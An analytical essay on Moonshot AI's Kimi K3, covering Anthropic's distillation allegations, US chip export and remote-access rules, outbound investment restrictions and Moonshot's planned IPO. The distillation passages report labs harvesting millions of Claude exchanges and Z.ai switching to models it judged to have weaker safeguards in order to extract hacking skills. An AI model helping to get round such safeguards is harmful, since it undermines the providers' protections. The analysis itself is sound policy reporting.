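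MiniMax accounts for most of the February total that is often quoted in stories about Moonshot. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Moonshot's exchanges focused on agents, coding, data analysis and computer vision, and later on Claude's reasoning. Anthropic says it identified Moonshot by matching information attached to the requests with the public profiles of senior staff. This evidence is fairly specific, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records.

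The September figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Alibaba accounts for 151 million exchanges and Moonshot for over 23 million, all between May and July. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi make up the rest. The total is about 190 million, and Moonshot's share is about 12 per cent. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) rounds the total to nearly 200 million.

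Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot passed some customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. In one ten-day period it counted almost 300,000 such requests. It says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them to train its own models. Anthropic doesn't say which Kimi model the customers had asked for, or which one Moonshot trained on the results. (It is more precise about Alibaba, naming Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.)

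Only Kratsios named K3 in the accusation. He wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic’s Fable" (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). He also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling US models on a large scale. Researchers quickly pointed to the lack of evidence (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

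Anthropic's September report, published seven weeks later, describes Moonshot's campaign as aimed at Claude Opus. The only lab it describes trying to distil Fable is Z.ai. The government may know something Anthropic chose not to publish, but the public evidence that Moonshot copied from Opus is much stronger than the public evidence that it copied from Fable.

### The replies from Moonshot and Beijing

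Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, answered Kratsios with a joke. He wrote that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a Guinness World Record by building a frontier model in 15 days. Wallstreetcn reported the exchange in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

Xia's dates are wrong. Fable 5 came out in June (Nusca, 2026), just over five weeks before K3's launch. That is still far too short to design and pretrain a model of K3's size, so Xia is right that K3 can't have come from Fable. But it is long enough to collect some of Fable's answers and use them in the last stages of training. Xia's joke also doesn't address Opus, which was available much earlier.

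China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation, and Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) quotes its view that the US claims have no basis in fact or law. The ministry also argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. That point is fair, but it defends only the method, and Anthropic's complaint is about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service.

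Moonshot's fullest answer is the technical report it released with K3's weights. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes it as a 47-page explanation of how Moonshot built the model. Besides Kimi Delta Attention, the design includes what Moonshot calls Attention Residuals. In a standard model, each layer adds its result to a running total, which later layers receive. With Attention Residuals, a later layer can draw selectively on the individual results of earlier layers.

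Anyone can check these features in the published weights, and Moonshot could not have extracted them from Claude's answers. The report's abstract on Hugging Face attributes the 2.5-fold gain in efficiency to both the new design and "refined training and data recipes". The training data could have included text from Claude, but no one can tell from the weights whether it did.

### From millions of exchanges to K3

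An exchange is one request and one answer. Assume that each contains 2,000 tokens, and compare the totals with the 15.5 trillion tokens of K2's pretraining:

| Exchanges | Tokens | Share of K2's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, February report: 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 0.04 per cent |
| Three labs, February report: 16 million | 32 billion | 0.2 per cent |
| Moonshot, September report: 23 million | 46 billion | 0.3 per cent |
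| Five labs, September report: 190 million | 380 billion | 2.5 per cent |

These amounts are far too small to replace pretraining. Even if Moonshot had obtained every exchange in the table, it would still have needed nearly all of its own pretraining text.

These numbers are large for post-training. Xiaomi's whole campaign, which Anthropic considered worth reporting, involved about 400,000 exchanges. Post-training is also where a model learns to work as an agent, so a relatively small amount of good text can change its behaviour greatly. Anthropic says it found significant gains in its own research from fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs collected, though it gives no figures.

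The assumption of 2,000 tokens per exchange could be far too low, because a coding agent may send a long program with every request. At 20,000 tokens each, Moonshot's 23 million exchanges would total 460 billion tokens, equal to 3 per cent of K2's pretraining data. Much of that would be the same program sent repeatedly, so there would be less new text.

The exchanges may not all have become training data. Some were ordinary customers' requests, and Moonshot saved only some of those, though the share is unknown. The September count also runs to July, so some exchanges probably came too late to be used in training Kimi K3, which launched on July 16.

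K3's test results are another reason to doubt that copying explains most of its ability. On the public leaderboard for DeepSWE, a software engineering test, K3 scored 67.3 and Opus 4.8 scored 59, according to Moonshot's launch post. K3 also scored higher on a set of graduate-level science questions, 93.5 to 91, but lower on Humanity's Last Exam, 43.5 to 49.8. A model trained only to imitate another model's text usually ends up somewhat worse than the original. It can do better if the developer keeps only the correct answers, combines the outputs of several models or adds reinforcement learning, but then the developer's own work accounts for part of the result.

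Just Security argues that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". That is probably true for Moonshot. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation and uses it to argue for export controls, but its account is detailed, and it made similar allegations about Moonshot twice in seven months. Most likely, Claude's outputs helped with K3's post-training, above all in coding and agent work, and Moonshot did the pretraining and design itself. It is unknown how many benchmark points this help added. The disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributed to K3 or, as EconoTimes notes, to Chinese AI as a whole.

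### When US labs make copying harder

If Chinese labs depend heavily on US outputs, their progress should slow when US labs protect those outputs better. Z.ai's experience is some evidence for this. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to learn hacking skills from Fable before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because Fable's safeguards made the attempts less useful. Its researchers switched to another US lab's leading model and used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic says they chose these models because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

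Z.ai looked for a second source when its first source of US outputs failed. That is good evidence of demand, but it concerns only one skill, and Z.ai found a substitute.

Some observers also attribute the delay of Z.ai's flagship model partly to better US safeguards. The delay is weaker evidence than the switch, because outsiders couldn't distinguish it from a delay caused by a chip shortage or a failed training run. The evidence would be stronger if several Chinese labs slowed down soon after the safeguards changed, while their compute supply stayed the same.

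Moonshot hasn't slowed in that way. Anthropic added protection for Claude's reasoning with Fable 5.1, around the start of September. Seven weeks later, Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, a much stronger model than K3. Moonshot may still have been using exchanges it saved before the change, so a model trained entirely after it would be a better test.

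## How Moonshot gets its chips, and what the November 2026 rule changed

In late July, Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that Moonshot's next large model, Kimi K4, would be significantly larger than K3 and that the company was seeking more access to Blackwell chips, an advanced Nvidia line. The US bars Nvidia from selling those chips to Chinese companies. Chinese companies had still been able to rent them in other countries, but a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now restricts renting as well.

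### Importing, renting in China and renting abroad

Moonshot can import chips and run them itself, rent chips in a Chinese data centre, or rent them in a data centre abroad. Its engineers can do the same work from Beijing in each case, but US export controls treated the three options very differently.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. BIS used to refuse applications by default, but on 15 January 2026 it switched to case-by-case decisions for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Federal Register, 2026). The change applied only to chips shipped from the United States.

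TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The H200 has the same processing speed and more memory. It falls below both limits, and Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* names it as eligible. A Blackwell B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the Blackwell line, including the GB300, stayed under the presumption of denial.

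Even H200 licences came with conditions. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the exporter had to show that the total processing power of these shipments would not exceed half of what it shipped to customers in the United States. It also had to list any Chinese companies that would use the chips remotely. If a Chinese cloud company wanted H200s to rent to Moonshot, the exporter would have to list Moonshot. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* also reports a 25 per cent tariff.

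Renting abroad was much simpler. In January 2009 BIS advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Blackwell chips and rent them to a company that Nvidia could not sell them to.

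Before 19 November 2026, then, the position was roughly this:

| Route | H200 | Blackwell, including the GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Importing chips into China | Licence needed; case-by-case decisions since January 2026 | Licence needed; BIS normally refused |
| Renting in a Chinese data centre | No licence for the rental, but the chips needed one to enter China | No licence for the rental, but the chips could rarely enter China legally |
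| Renting abroad from a non-Chinese owner | No licence for the rental | No licence for the rental |

A Chinese company could not get round the import rules by buying chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS has required a licence for such sales since 17 November 2023, according to its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Under the January 2026 rule, the presumption was that BIS would deny these licences.

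This requirement became unclear for a while, however. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration moved it, for the most powerful chips, into a broader regulation called the AI Diffusion Rule. That May BIS announced that it would not enforce the broader rule, and exporters began to ask whether the older requirement had survived. BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that it had. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes an 18-month gap in which Chinese firms may have bought Blackwell chips without licences, but Trump administration officials dispute that there was any gap. (Even counted from January 2025, it lasted less than 17 months.)

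### What is known about Moonshot's supply

Moonshot reportedly has access to a cluster of about 20,000 chips from Alibaba's cloud business. That would be a large supply for a company of 300 people, but the cluster's value depends on which chips it contains and how many other customers share them.

The most serious allegation came from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, in the July post that also accused Moonshot of distilling Claude. He wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models (Stan, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). He said this broke US export rules.

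The law treated acquiring servers differently from accessing them. If Moonshot or one of its subsidiaries bought GB300 servers, the seller needed a licence wherever the servers were. But if a Thai company bought the chips and rented them to Moonshot, BIS's 2009 advice suggests that the rental itself was legal.

Other reporting supports the claim about access. Chen's report that Moonshot wanted "additional" Blackwell chips implies that it already had access to some. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for developing K3. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that in November Moonshot gave up a deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. These accounts all come from unnamed people, but they are consistent and suggest that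 Moonshot normally rents chips abroad. They don't show that it owned a GB300 server.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded in July that the US should embrace Chinese AI and not ban it, Stan reports. His response left open whether Kratsios had his facts right. Huang later moved some way towards the government's view of smuggling in general. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, he testified that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, PBS News reported.

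Sales records could settle the claim about ownership if they tied particular servers to Moonshot or a subsidiary. The date of sale would also matter, because a seller who acted before the May 2026 guidance might argue that the licence requirement was unclear. For Thailand, the key documents are the rental contract and the ownership records of the company that held the chips. If Moonshot secretly controlled that company, the rental was effectively a purchase. Moonshot's prospectus might contain some of this information, since investors will want to know how much the company has committed to spend on rented compute and with whom.

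### The July subscription pause

K3's launch showed how little spare compute Moonshot had. On 19 July, within days of the launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions. Requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its forecasts and were approaching the limits of its clusters, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Moonshot reserved the available compute for existing subscribers and promised to reopen subscriptions in batches as it added capacity. It also planned to split memberships into two plans, one of them only for coding, to match compute to demand more closely.

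During the pause, Moonshot had more paying customers than it could serve. Each extra chip could have brought in extra sales, while marketing or a lower price would only have lengthened the queue. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, treats the pause as a sign of China's wider difficulty in getting AI chips.

Export controls probably weren't the only cause. Moonshot had underestimated demand, and an American lab that did the same could also run out of capacity for a few days. K3 also takes a lot of computing power to serve, because coding and agent tasks call it again and again. The controls have the most effect on how quickly a company can recover from underestimating demand. A US lab can buy or rent any chip on the market, while Moonshot had to find chips it could legally use.

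The pause in new consumer subscriptions shows that Moonshot had to ration compute among its customers while it was also planning K4, and chips being used to serve customers cannot train a new model at the same time. The pause doesn't show how many sales the company lost, because most of its revenue comes from its API.

### How the November rule works

BIS issued the rule at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Its stated purpose is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

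The rule works through the sale of chips, because BIS has not abandoned its old position that remote access is not in itself an export. Whoever exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The law firm alert Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main tests:

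- **Threshold:** the licence requirement applies when a data centre provides more than 12 million TPP to the restricted customers. Cornelißen gives this as about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. Data centres that share work and data over a network count as one.
- **Customers:** the restricted customers are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China (including Hong Kong), Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
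- **Later changes:** the requirement also applies if a data centre buys chips for another purpose and later uses them to serve Chinese companies above the threshold.

Moonshot is based in Beijing, so it counts as Chinese whether its legal parent is in the Cayman Islands or on the mainland. A Singapore subsidiary would also count.

This test depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so a data centre in Germany that rents to Moonshot faces the same threshold as one in Thailand. Both law firms describe the test this way, but *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the new restrictions as covering data centres in embargoed countries.

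A separate part of the rule does depend on location. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. The list includes Thailand, where Kratsios said Moonshot had used GB300s, and Indonesia, where it had arranged the $150 million deal. Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. Stan also mentions an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which is of no use for training a language model.

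Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they risk restrictions on their future chip purchases. The rule therefore did not immediately cut off Moonshot's existing overseas compute, some of which may still have been running in early December.

In the rule, BIS also made claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these claims significant but contestable. If they are correct, renting GB300s in Thailand might have been illegal despite the 2009 advice.

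### What fits under the threshold

A rough calculation shows how little training a lab could do within the limit. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. K3 has 104 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did K2, the total would be about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a large training run might achieve 40 per cent of that.

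On those assumptions, pretraining K3 would take about a year on 750 H100s and two weeks on 20,000. These estimates leave out reinforcement learning, failed runs and earlier experiments, and Moonshot may have used more text for K3 than for K2. K4 would take longer, so a data centre under the threshold is almost useless for pretraining it.

Serving customers is more feasible. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 linked chips, so 330 B200s could host five copies. Moonshot might rent that many at each of several independent sites, but sites that balanced their workloads over a network could count as linked and together exceed the threshold.

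The Indonesian deal was probably far too large to qualify. If renting a Blackwell chip costs $40,000 a year, Moonshot could spend about $13 million a year at one site without passing the threshold, and at that rate would need more than 11 years to spend $150 million. Whatever its size, the deal also depended on chips in a country that now needs a licence to receive them.

### Kimi K4 in mid-2027

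Moonshot expects the usual gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to a Reuters report of 26 November carried in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so K4 would have been due around January 2027. Cornelißen notes that a 12-month gap would delay it to mid-2027.

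The estimate comes from unnamed insiders and assumes that Moonshot loses all its overseas compute. Licences, or a slow end to existing contracts, could shorten the delay. Moonshot also has reasons to describe the problem selectively, although a company trying to sell shares has little to gain from saying its next product will be late. The abandoned Indonesian deal is firmer evidence that the rule has had an effect, because Moonshot dropped it the week BIS announced the rule.

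Z.ai has a similar problem. It had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, then aimed for the end of the year, but insiders said the US restrictions could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule is unlikely to be the only cause, because Z.ai missed the November date so soon after the rule appeared. Better protection against distillation may also have contributed.

The timing is awkward for Moonshot, which hopes to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027. On the old schedule, investors might have seen K4 before they bought shares. Now they may have to judge the company on K3.1 Pro. That model would be about nine months old by July 2027, a long time given how often US labs release new ones.

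Moonshot has reportedly looked for capacity in Europe and approached Chinese chipmakers. None of the five countries on the new list is in Europe, so a European data centre can still import chips more easily than an Indonesian one. But if it rents Moonshot more capacity than the threshold, its suppliers may need a licence, so Europe looks more promising for serving customers than for training K4.

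### Whether Chinese chips can fill the gap

US rules don't limit how many Chinese-made chips Moonshot can use in China, and other Chinese labs have shown that such chips can do serious work. MiniMax runs its M4 model on Huawei chips, and Meituan has trained a large model on Chinese hardware. Training is more demanding than running a finished model, whose copies can work independently on small groups of chips. In training, thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly for weeks, and a few faulty ones can hold up all the rest.

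Meituan's model is good evidence that a Chinese lab can train without Nvidia, but weaker evidence that Moonshot could do so on its usual schedule. Meituan may have needed more chips, electricity or engineering time than it would have with Blackwell, and Moonshot would have to adapt training software it has been running on Nvidia's chips. Moonshot would also have to compete for supply with richer companies, including its shareholder Alibaba.

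Moonshot's behaviour suggests that it did not consider Chinese chips an equal substitute. It was looking for more Blackwell chips in July and still had a $150 million deal for them in November, although it could have spent that money on Chinese chips. It also forecast that losing access to compute abroad would double the time between its models to 12 months, which would not happen if Chinese chips could replace the lost compute within a few months. Chinese chips could still make a large difference by 2028 or so, especially if Moonshot used them to serve customers and kept its best Nvidia chips for training.

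Moonshot could also get H200s if BIS grants the licences. It would need more than two H200s to match the TPP of one B200, but its Nvidia software would need far fewer changes to run on them than on Chinese chips.

### Chip controls in Congress

The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which targets the same rentals, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl. In early December Congress was also considering stricter chip controls for its annual defence bill, and lawmakers were seeking President Trump's approval, The Washington Sun reported. BIS can revise its own rule after public comments close on 19 January 2027, but a later administration would need Congress to undo a law.

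## Whether US controls left capital untouched

The chip rules may delay Kimi K4, but they don't stop Moonshot from raising billions of dollars to pay for it. On 4 September The Next Web argued that this was where US policy had failed, because Washington had restricted hardware "and the money was left alone". Broken into steps, the argument runs:

1. Washington designed its controls to slow China's leading AI labs.
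2. The controls restricted chips and left money alone.
3. With enough money, a lab can compete anyway.
4. Western banks are now helping Moonshot raise that money.
5. US policy therefore has a gap, and the gap is capital.

The claim that US controls left capital untouched is wrong as it stands. Since January 2025, the US has restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies under rules the article doesn't mention. Those rules probably forbid an American fund from buying new Moonshot shares privately, but an exception for listed shares lets the same fund buy shares in the IPO.

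### The aim of the controls

It is broadly true that Washington wanted to slow Chinese labs, but its stated aim is narrower. The investment rules, for example, ban deals that could "significantly advance the military, intelligence, surveillance, or cyber-enabled capabilities" of a rival country. Holding back a company like Moonshot is a means of preventing such advances. In January 2026, BIS also began considering licences for Nvidia's H200 chips, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to deny compute to every Chinese lab.

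The Next Web's main evidence that US controls failed is that Moonshot trained K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips, reportedly H200s. If that is true, the controls failed to restrict access to chips, which was their purpose. Moonshot also built K3 with private money before it applied to list, so K3 isn't evidence that a public share sale defeats US policy.

### The rules on American money

The investment rules carry out an order President Biden signed in August 2023. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) applies them to American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised in the United States, and anyone in the country. These people and companies may not make certain investments in Chinese businesses working on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI, and must report others.

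A business counts as Chinese if it has its headquarters, main place of business or legal home in China. Moonshot's move from the Cayman Islands therefore made no difference. (Its old Cayman parent would normally have counted too, because the rules reach a holding company that controls a Chinese AI business, even by contract, and gets most of its revenue from it.)

For AI, the treatment depends mainly on how many arithmetic operations the company used to train its system:

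| What the Chinese company develops | American investment in it |
|---|---|
| An AI system trained with more than 10²³ operations | Allowed, but the investor must report it |
| An AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Banned |
| A system trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Banned |
| A system intended for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use | Banned at any size |
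| Any system in the reportable group, if the company is on the Entity List or certain other US lists | Banned |

Investors have 30 days after a deal closes to report it, so reporting doesn't give officials a chance to block the deal first. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program FAQs* (2024) confirm that the programme has no case-by-case review.

The rules cover share purchases, bonds that convert into shares, loans that come with a share of the profits or a board seat, and joint ventures. An American fund that swapped its Cayman shares for a stake in Moonshot's planned joint venture might therefore need to treat the swap as a new deal, even if its original investment was legal.

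Some American money can still reach Chinese AI labs indirectly. A US pension fund may not knowingly invest in a foreign venture fund that is likely to put money into banned Chinese AI deals, unless it commits no more than $2 million or has a contractual promise that the fund won't use its money that way. The rules also exempt binding commitments made before 2 January 2025. Venture funds collect committed money over several years, so money that an American investor committed in 2023 could probably reach a Chinese lab in 2026.

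Some evidence suggests that the restrictions have had an effect. Shortly before the January listings, The Information reported that US limits on investment had left Z.ai and MiniMax with a smaller pool of private capital. The Bamboo Works makes the same argument about Moonshot, saying that Chinese labs have had to rely on local funds, state-backed funds and large technology companies. By this account, the restrictions are part of the reason these companies turned to the stock market.

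Moonshot had still raised more than $5.5 billion by early September, with large Chinese companies among its recent investors, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). US controls seem to have affected who invested in Moonshot more than how much it could raise.

### Whether K3 is over the limit

The ban depends on whether Moonshot used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model. The usual estimate, which *Thomson* (2026), a technical paper on another family of models, also uses, is six operations per active parameter for each training token. (Two of the six run the model on the token, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameter.) With its 104 billion active parameters, K3 reaches the limit at:

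10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

The missing figure is the number of tokens Moonshot used to train K3. genaiassembling's detailed review of K3's technical report describes the design and the training system but gives no token count. Moonshot's earlier models allow some informed guesses. K2 used 15.5 trillion tokens, and Moonshot made K2.5 by training K2's base model on about 15 trillion more, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

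| Model and training text | Estimated operations | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| K2: 15.5 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 30 per cent |
| K2.5: 30.5 trillion in total | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 59 per cent |
| K3, if it used as much text as K2 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 97 per cent |
| K3, if it used as much text as K2.5 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 190 per cent |

K2 and K2.5 were well within the reportable range. K3 would stay below the limit only if Moonshot trained it on no more text than K2 and then did very little further training. That is unlikely, because labs usually give larger models more text and K3 went through extensive reinforcement learning, which the estimate leaves out. Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes for K3's training and evaluation, according to genaiassembling. The rule's wording covers the compute used to train a system and doesn't exclude later stages. Even with K2's amount of text, further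 training that used about 3.5 per cent as much compute as pretraining would therefore put K3 over the limit. K3.1 Pro then added substantially more training.

Under the rules, US investors are responsible for what they could have learned through a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", and an evasive answer from the company counts as a warning sign. Any US fund that considered the $50 billion private round should have asked Moonshot how much compute it used for training, and a truthful answer would probably have ruled out the investment.

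### The exception for listed shares

Another section of the rules, the U.S. Treasury's *Excepted transaction*, exempts investments in any publicly traded security, on any exchange and in any currency. The exemption covers deals that would otherwise be banned or have to be reported. It doesn't apply if the investor gets more than the normal protections for a minority shareholder.

That left some doubt about IPOs, because investors agree to buy the shares before trading starts. The Treasury settled most of it in guidance of 23 December 2025. According to *The Outbound Investment Rule* (2026), a summary by the law firm Debevoise, an American investor can sign a binding agreement before the IPO as long as the shares are already trading when it acquires them. The exception also covers later share sales by a listed company, if the new shares are the same as those already on the market.

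The same guidance removed a difficulty for investors in mainland companies like Moonshot. Chinese law may let a shareholder with as little as 1 per cent nominate directors, and the Treasury used to regard that as more than a normal minority right. It now accepts a right to nominate directors, though not to appoint them, if all similar minority shareholders have it. At a $50 billion valuation, 1 per cent of Moonshot would be worth $500 million. Few funds would have held that much, but the largest asset managers might have.

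If K3 is over the compute limit, an American fund that wants to put $100 million into Moonshot is barred from buying new shares in a private round. But the fund can buy shares in the IPO without reporting the purchase, as long as it receives them after trading has begun, and Moonshot would get the same $100 million.

The exception makes more sense if the worry is about expertise as well as cash. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* includes the transfer of American technology and know-how among lawmakers' concerns. A venture investor may sit on the board, help with recruitment and introduce customers, while a fund with a tiny stake in a listed company usually contributes only money. In ordinary trading, unlike in an IPO, the company doesn't get that money, because one investor is buying from another.

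Congress has since given the rules a firmer legal basis in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), which became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. The law firm Covington (2025) calls the Act's definition of covered transactions "essentially identical" to the Treasury's. The Act also makes exceptions for publicly traded securities and for banks' supporting services, including underwriting, according to JD Supra's *FY 2026 NDAA Includes New Statutory Framework for Outbound Investment Restrictions*.

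The Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue new regulations under the Act, and the existing ones apply until then, according to Steptoe, another law firm. Moonshot hopes to list in the first quarter of 2027, so the regulations could change in the weeks around its IPO.

### What $5 billion buys when chips are scarce

At $40,000 a year for each Blackwell chip, $5 billion would rent 125,000 for a year, more than six times the cluster Moonshot reportedly uses. But under the November rule, Moonshot can rent only about $13 million worth of chips a year at any one data centre before the centre's chip suppliers may need a licence. To spend even $1 billion a year within that limit, Moonshot would need about 75 data centres that didn't share work over a network.

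Moonshot already had billions of dollars from investors when it gave up its $150 million Indonesian deal in November, so the obstacle was evidently access to chips. The July subscription pause also fits a chip shortage, since a lab short of chips would run out when customers arrived. The Next Web draws nearly the opposite lesson from the pause, calling it "an unusual problem for a lab supposedly starved of compute".

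Money still helps Moonshot, which can spend it on Chinese chips, on H200s if BIS grants the licences, on engineers who make its models cheaper to run, and on smaller rentals for serving customers. It might also outbid other Chinese labs for the same limited supply, which would help Moonshot more than China's AI industry as a whole. The IPO money would come late for K4, though, unless Moonshot runs down its existing cash in the expectation of more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, notes that companies spend much of their research compute budget several months before a model's release, so by March 2027 Moonshot will have paid for much of a model due that summer.

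The US labs have far more money as well as better access to chips. OpenAI announced a round of up to $40 billion in March 2025, and Anthropic one of $13 billion that September. OpenAI's round alone was about seven times everything Moonshot had raised by the time it filed. An extra $5 billion would nearly double Moonshot's total but still leave it with far less money than its American rivals, even if it could buy the same chips.

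### Arranging, investing and lending

The Next Web treats the reported role of American banks as the clearest sign of a gap in US controls. But a bank can help a company raise money without providing any of its own, and the rules treat different kinds of help differently.

A bank that arranges the sale prepares documents, finds buyers and collects orders for a fee. Debevoise reports that the Treasury does not count this as a covered transaction if the bank acquires no shares. The money comes from the investors, who may or may not be American.

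**Underwriting** often includes a promise to buy any shares that nobody else wants, which can put the bank's own money at risk. A US bank that receives shares before they trade may be making a covered investment, but it can instead use a standby agreement, under which it takes unsold shares only after trading begins.

A bank invests if its own fund buys and keeps the shares. The fund then comes under the same rules as any other American buyer.

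Lending is mostly free of these restrictions. A US bank could give Moonshot an ordinary fixed-rate loan and accept shares as security. The bank would run into the restrictions if it took the shares after a default, or if the loan gave it part of the profits.

An American bank can't avoid the US rules by investing through a Hong Kong subsidiary, because the parent must take all reasonable steps to stop a company it controls from making a banned investment. But the rules don't require Goldman Sachs or Bank of America to refuse to arrange Moonshot's share sale.

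The Next Web is right that American banks can legally work on the listing, but it is less clear how much the listing depends on them. CICC is Chinese and Deutsche Bank is German, and either could carry on if the Americans withdrew. The American banks probably help mainly by bringing contacts with large foreign investors and a familiar name that reassures them, which might raise the price of the shares.

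### Sanctions and the Entity List

US officials have stronger tools than the investment rules. On 21 July, five days after K3's launch, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese AI developers with sanctions, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). The threat of an Entity List designation also hung over them. These are different measures, and "sanctions" could itself mean either of two Treasury lists:

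| Measure | What it restricts | Effect on a Moonshot share sale |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List (Commerce) | Supplying the company with US goods, software and technology | Americans could still buy listed shares, but the business might be worth less |
| Chinese military-industrial companies list (Treasury) | Buying and selling the company's listed securities | Closed to American investors |
| Specially Designated Nationals list (Treasury) | Almost all dealings with the company | American banks and investors would have to leave, and many foreign banks probably would too |

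The exception for listed shares gives no protection against the Treasury lists, because the investment rules leave other sanctions law in force.

Treasury Secretary Bessent could use his own department's lists, but the Commerce Department controls the Entity List, and the two departments don't always agree. In a 17 November letter, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) cited press reports that Bessent and other officials had blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for keeping Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, off the list. If those reports are right, a threat from Bessent to put Moonshot on the Entity List is weaker than it sounds. No outlet appears to have reported either kind of designation against Moonshot by early December.

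The case of Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, shows that the Entity List does little to stop a company from going public. The US added the company to the list in January 2025. That July, it was considering a Hong Kong IPO of about $300 million, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Challenger Zhipu Said to Weigh Shifting IPO to Hong Kong* (2025). It raised nearly twice that amount in January 2026 and several billion dollars more in July 2026. The designation banned Americans from investing in the company privately, regardless of how much compute it used to train its models, but they could buy its shares once they were publicly traded.

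Moonshot would have more to lose than Z.ai did from being put on the Entity List. It wants to raise at least five times as much as Z.ai raised in January, and it depends heavily on Nvidia chips. Z.ai's investors also had a year to get used to its designation before deciding whether to buy shares. If Commerce added Moonshot to the list during bookbuilding, investors would have days to work out how losing US technology would affect its sales, and some would probably cancel their orders.

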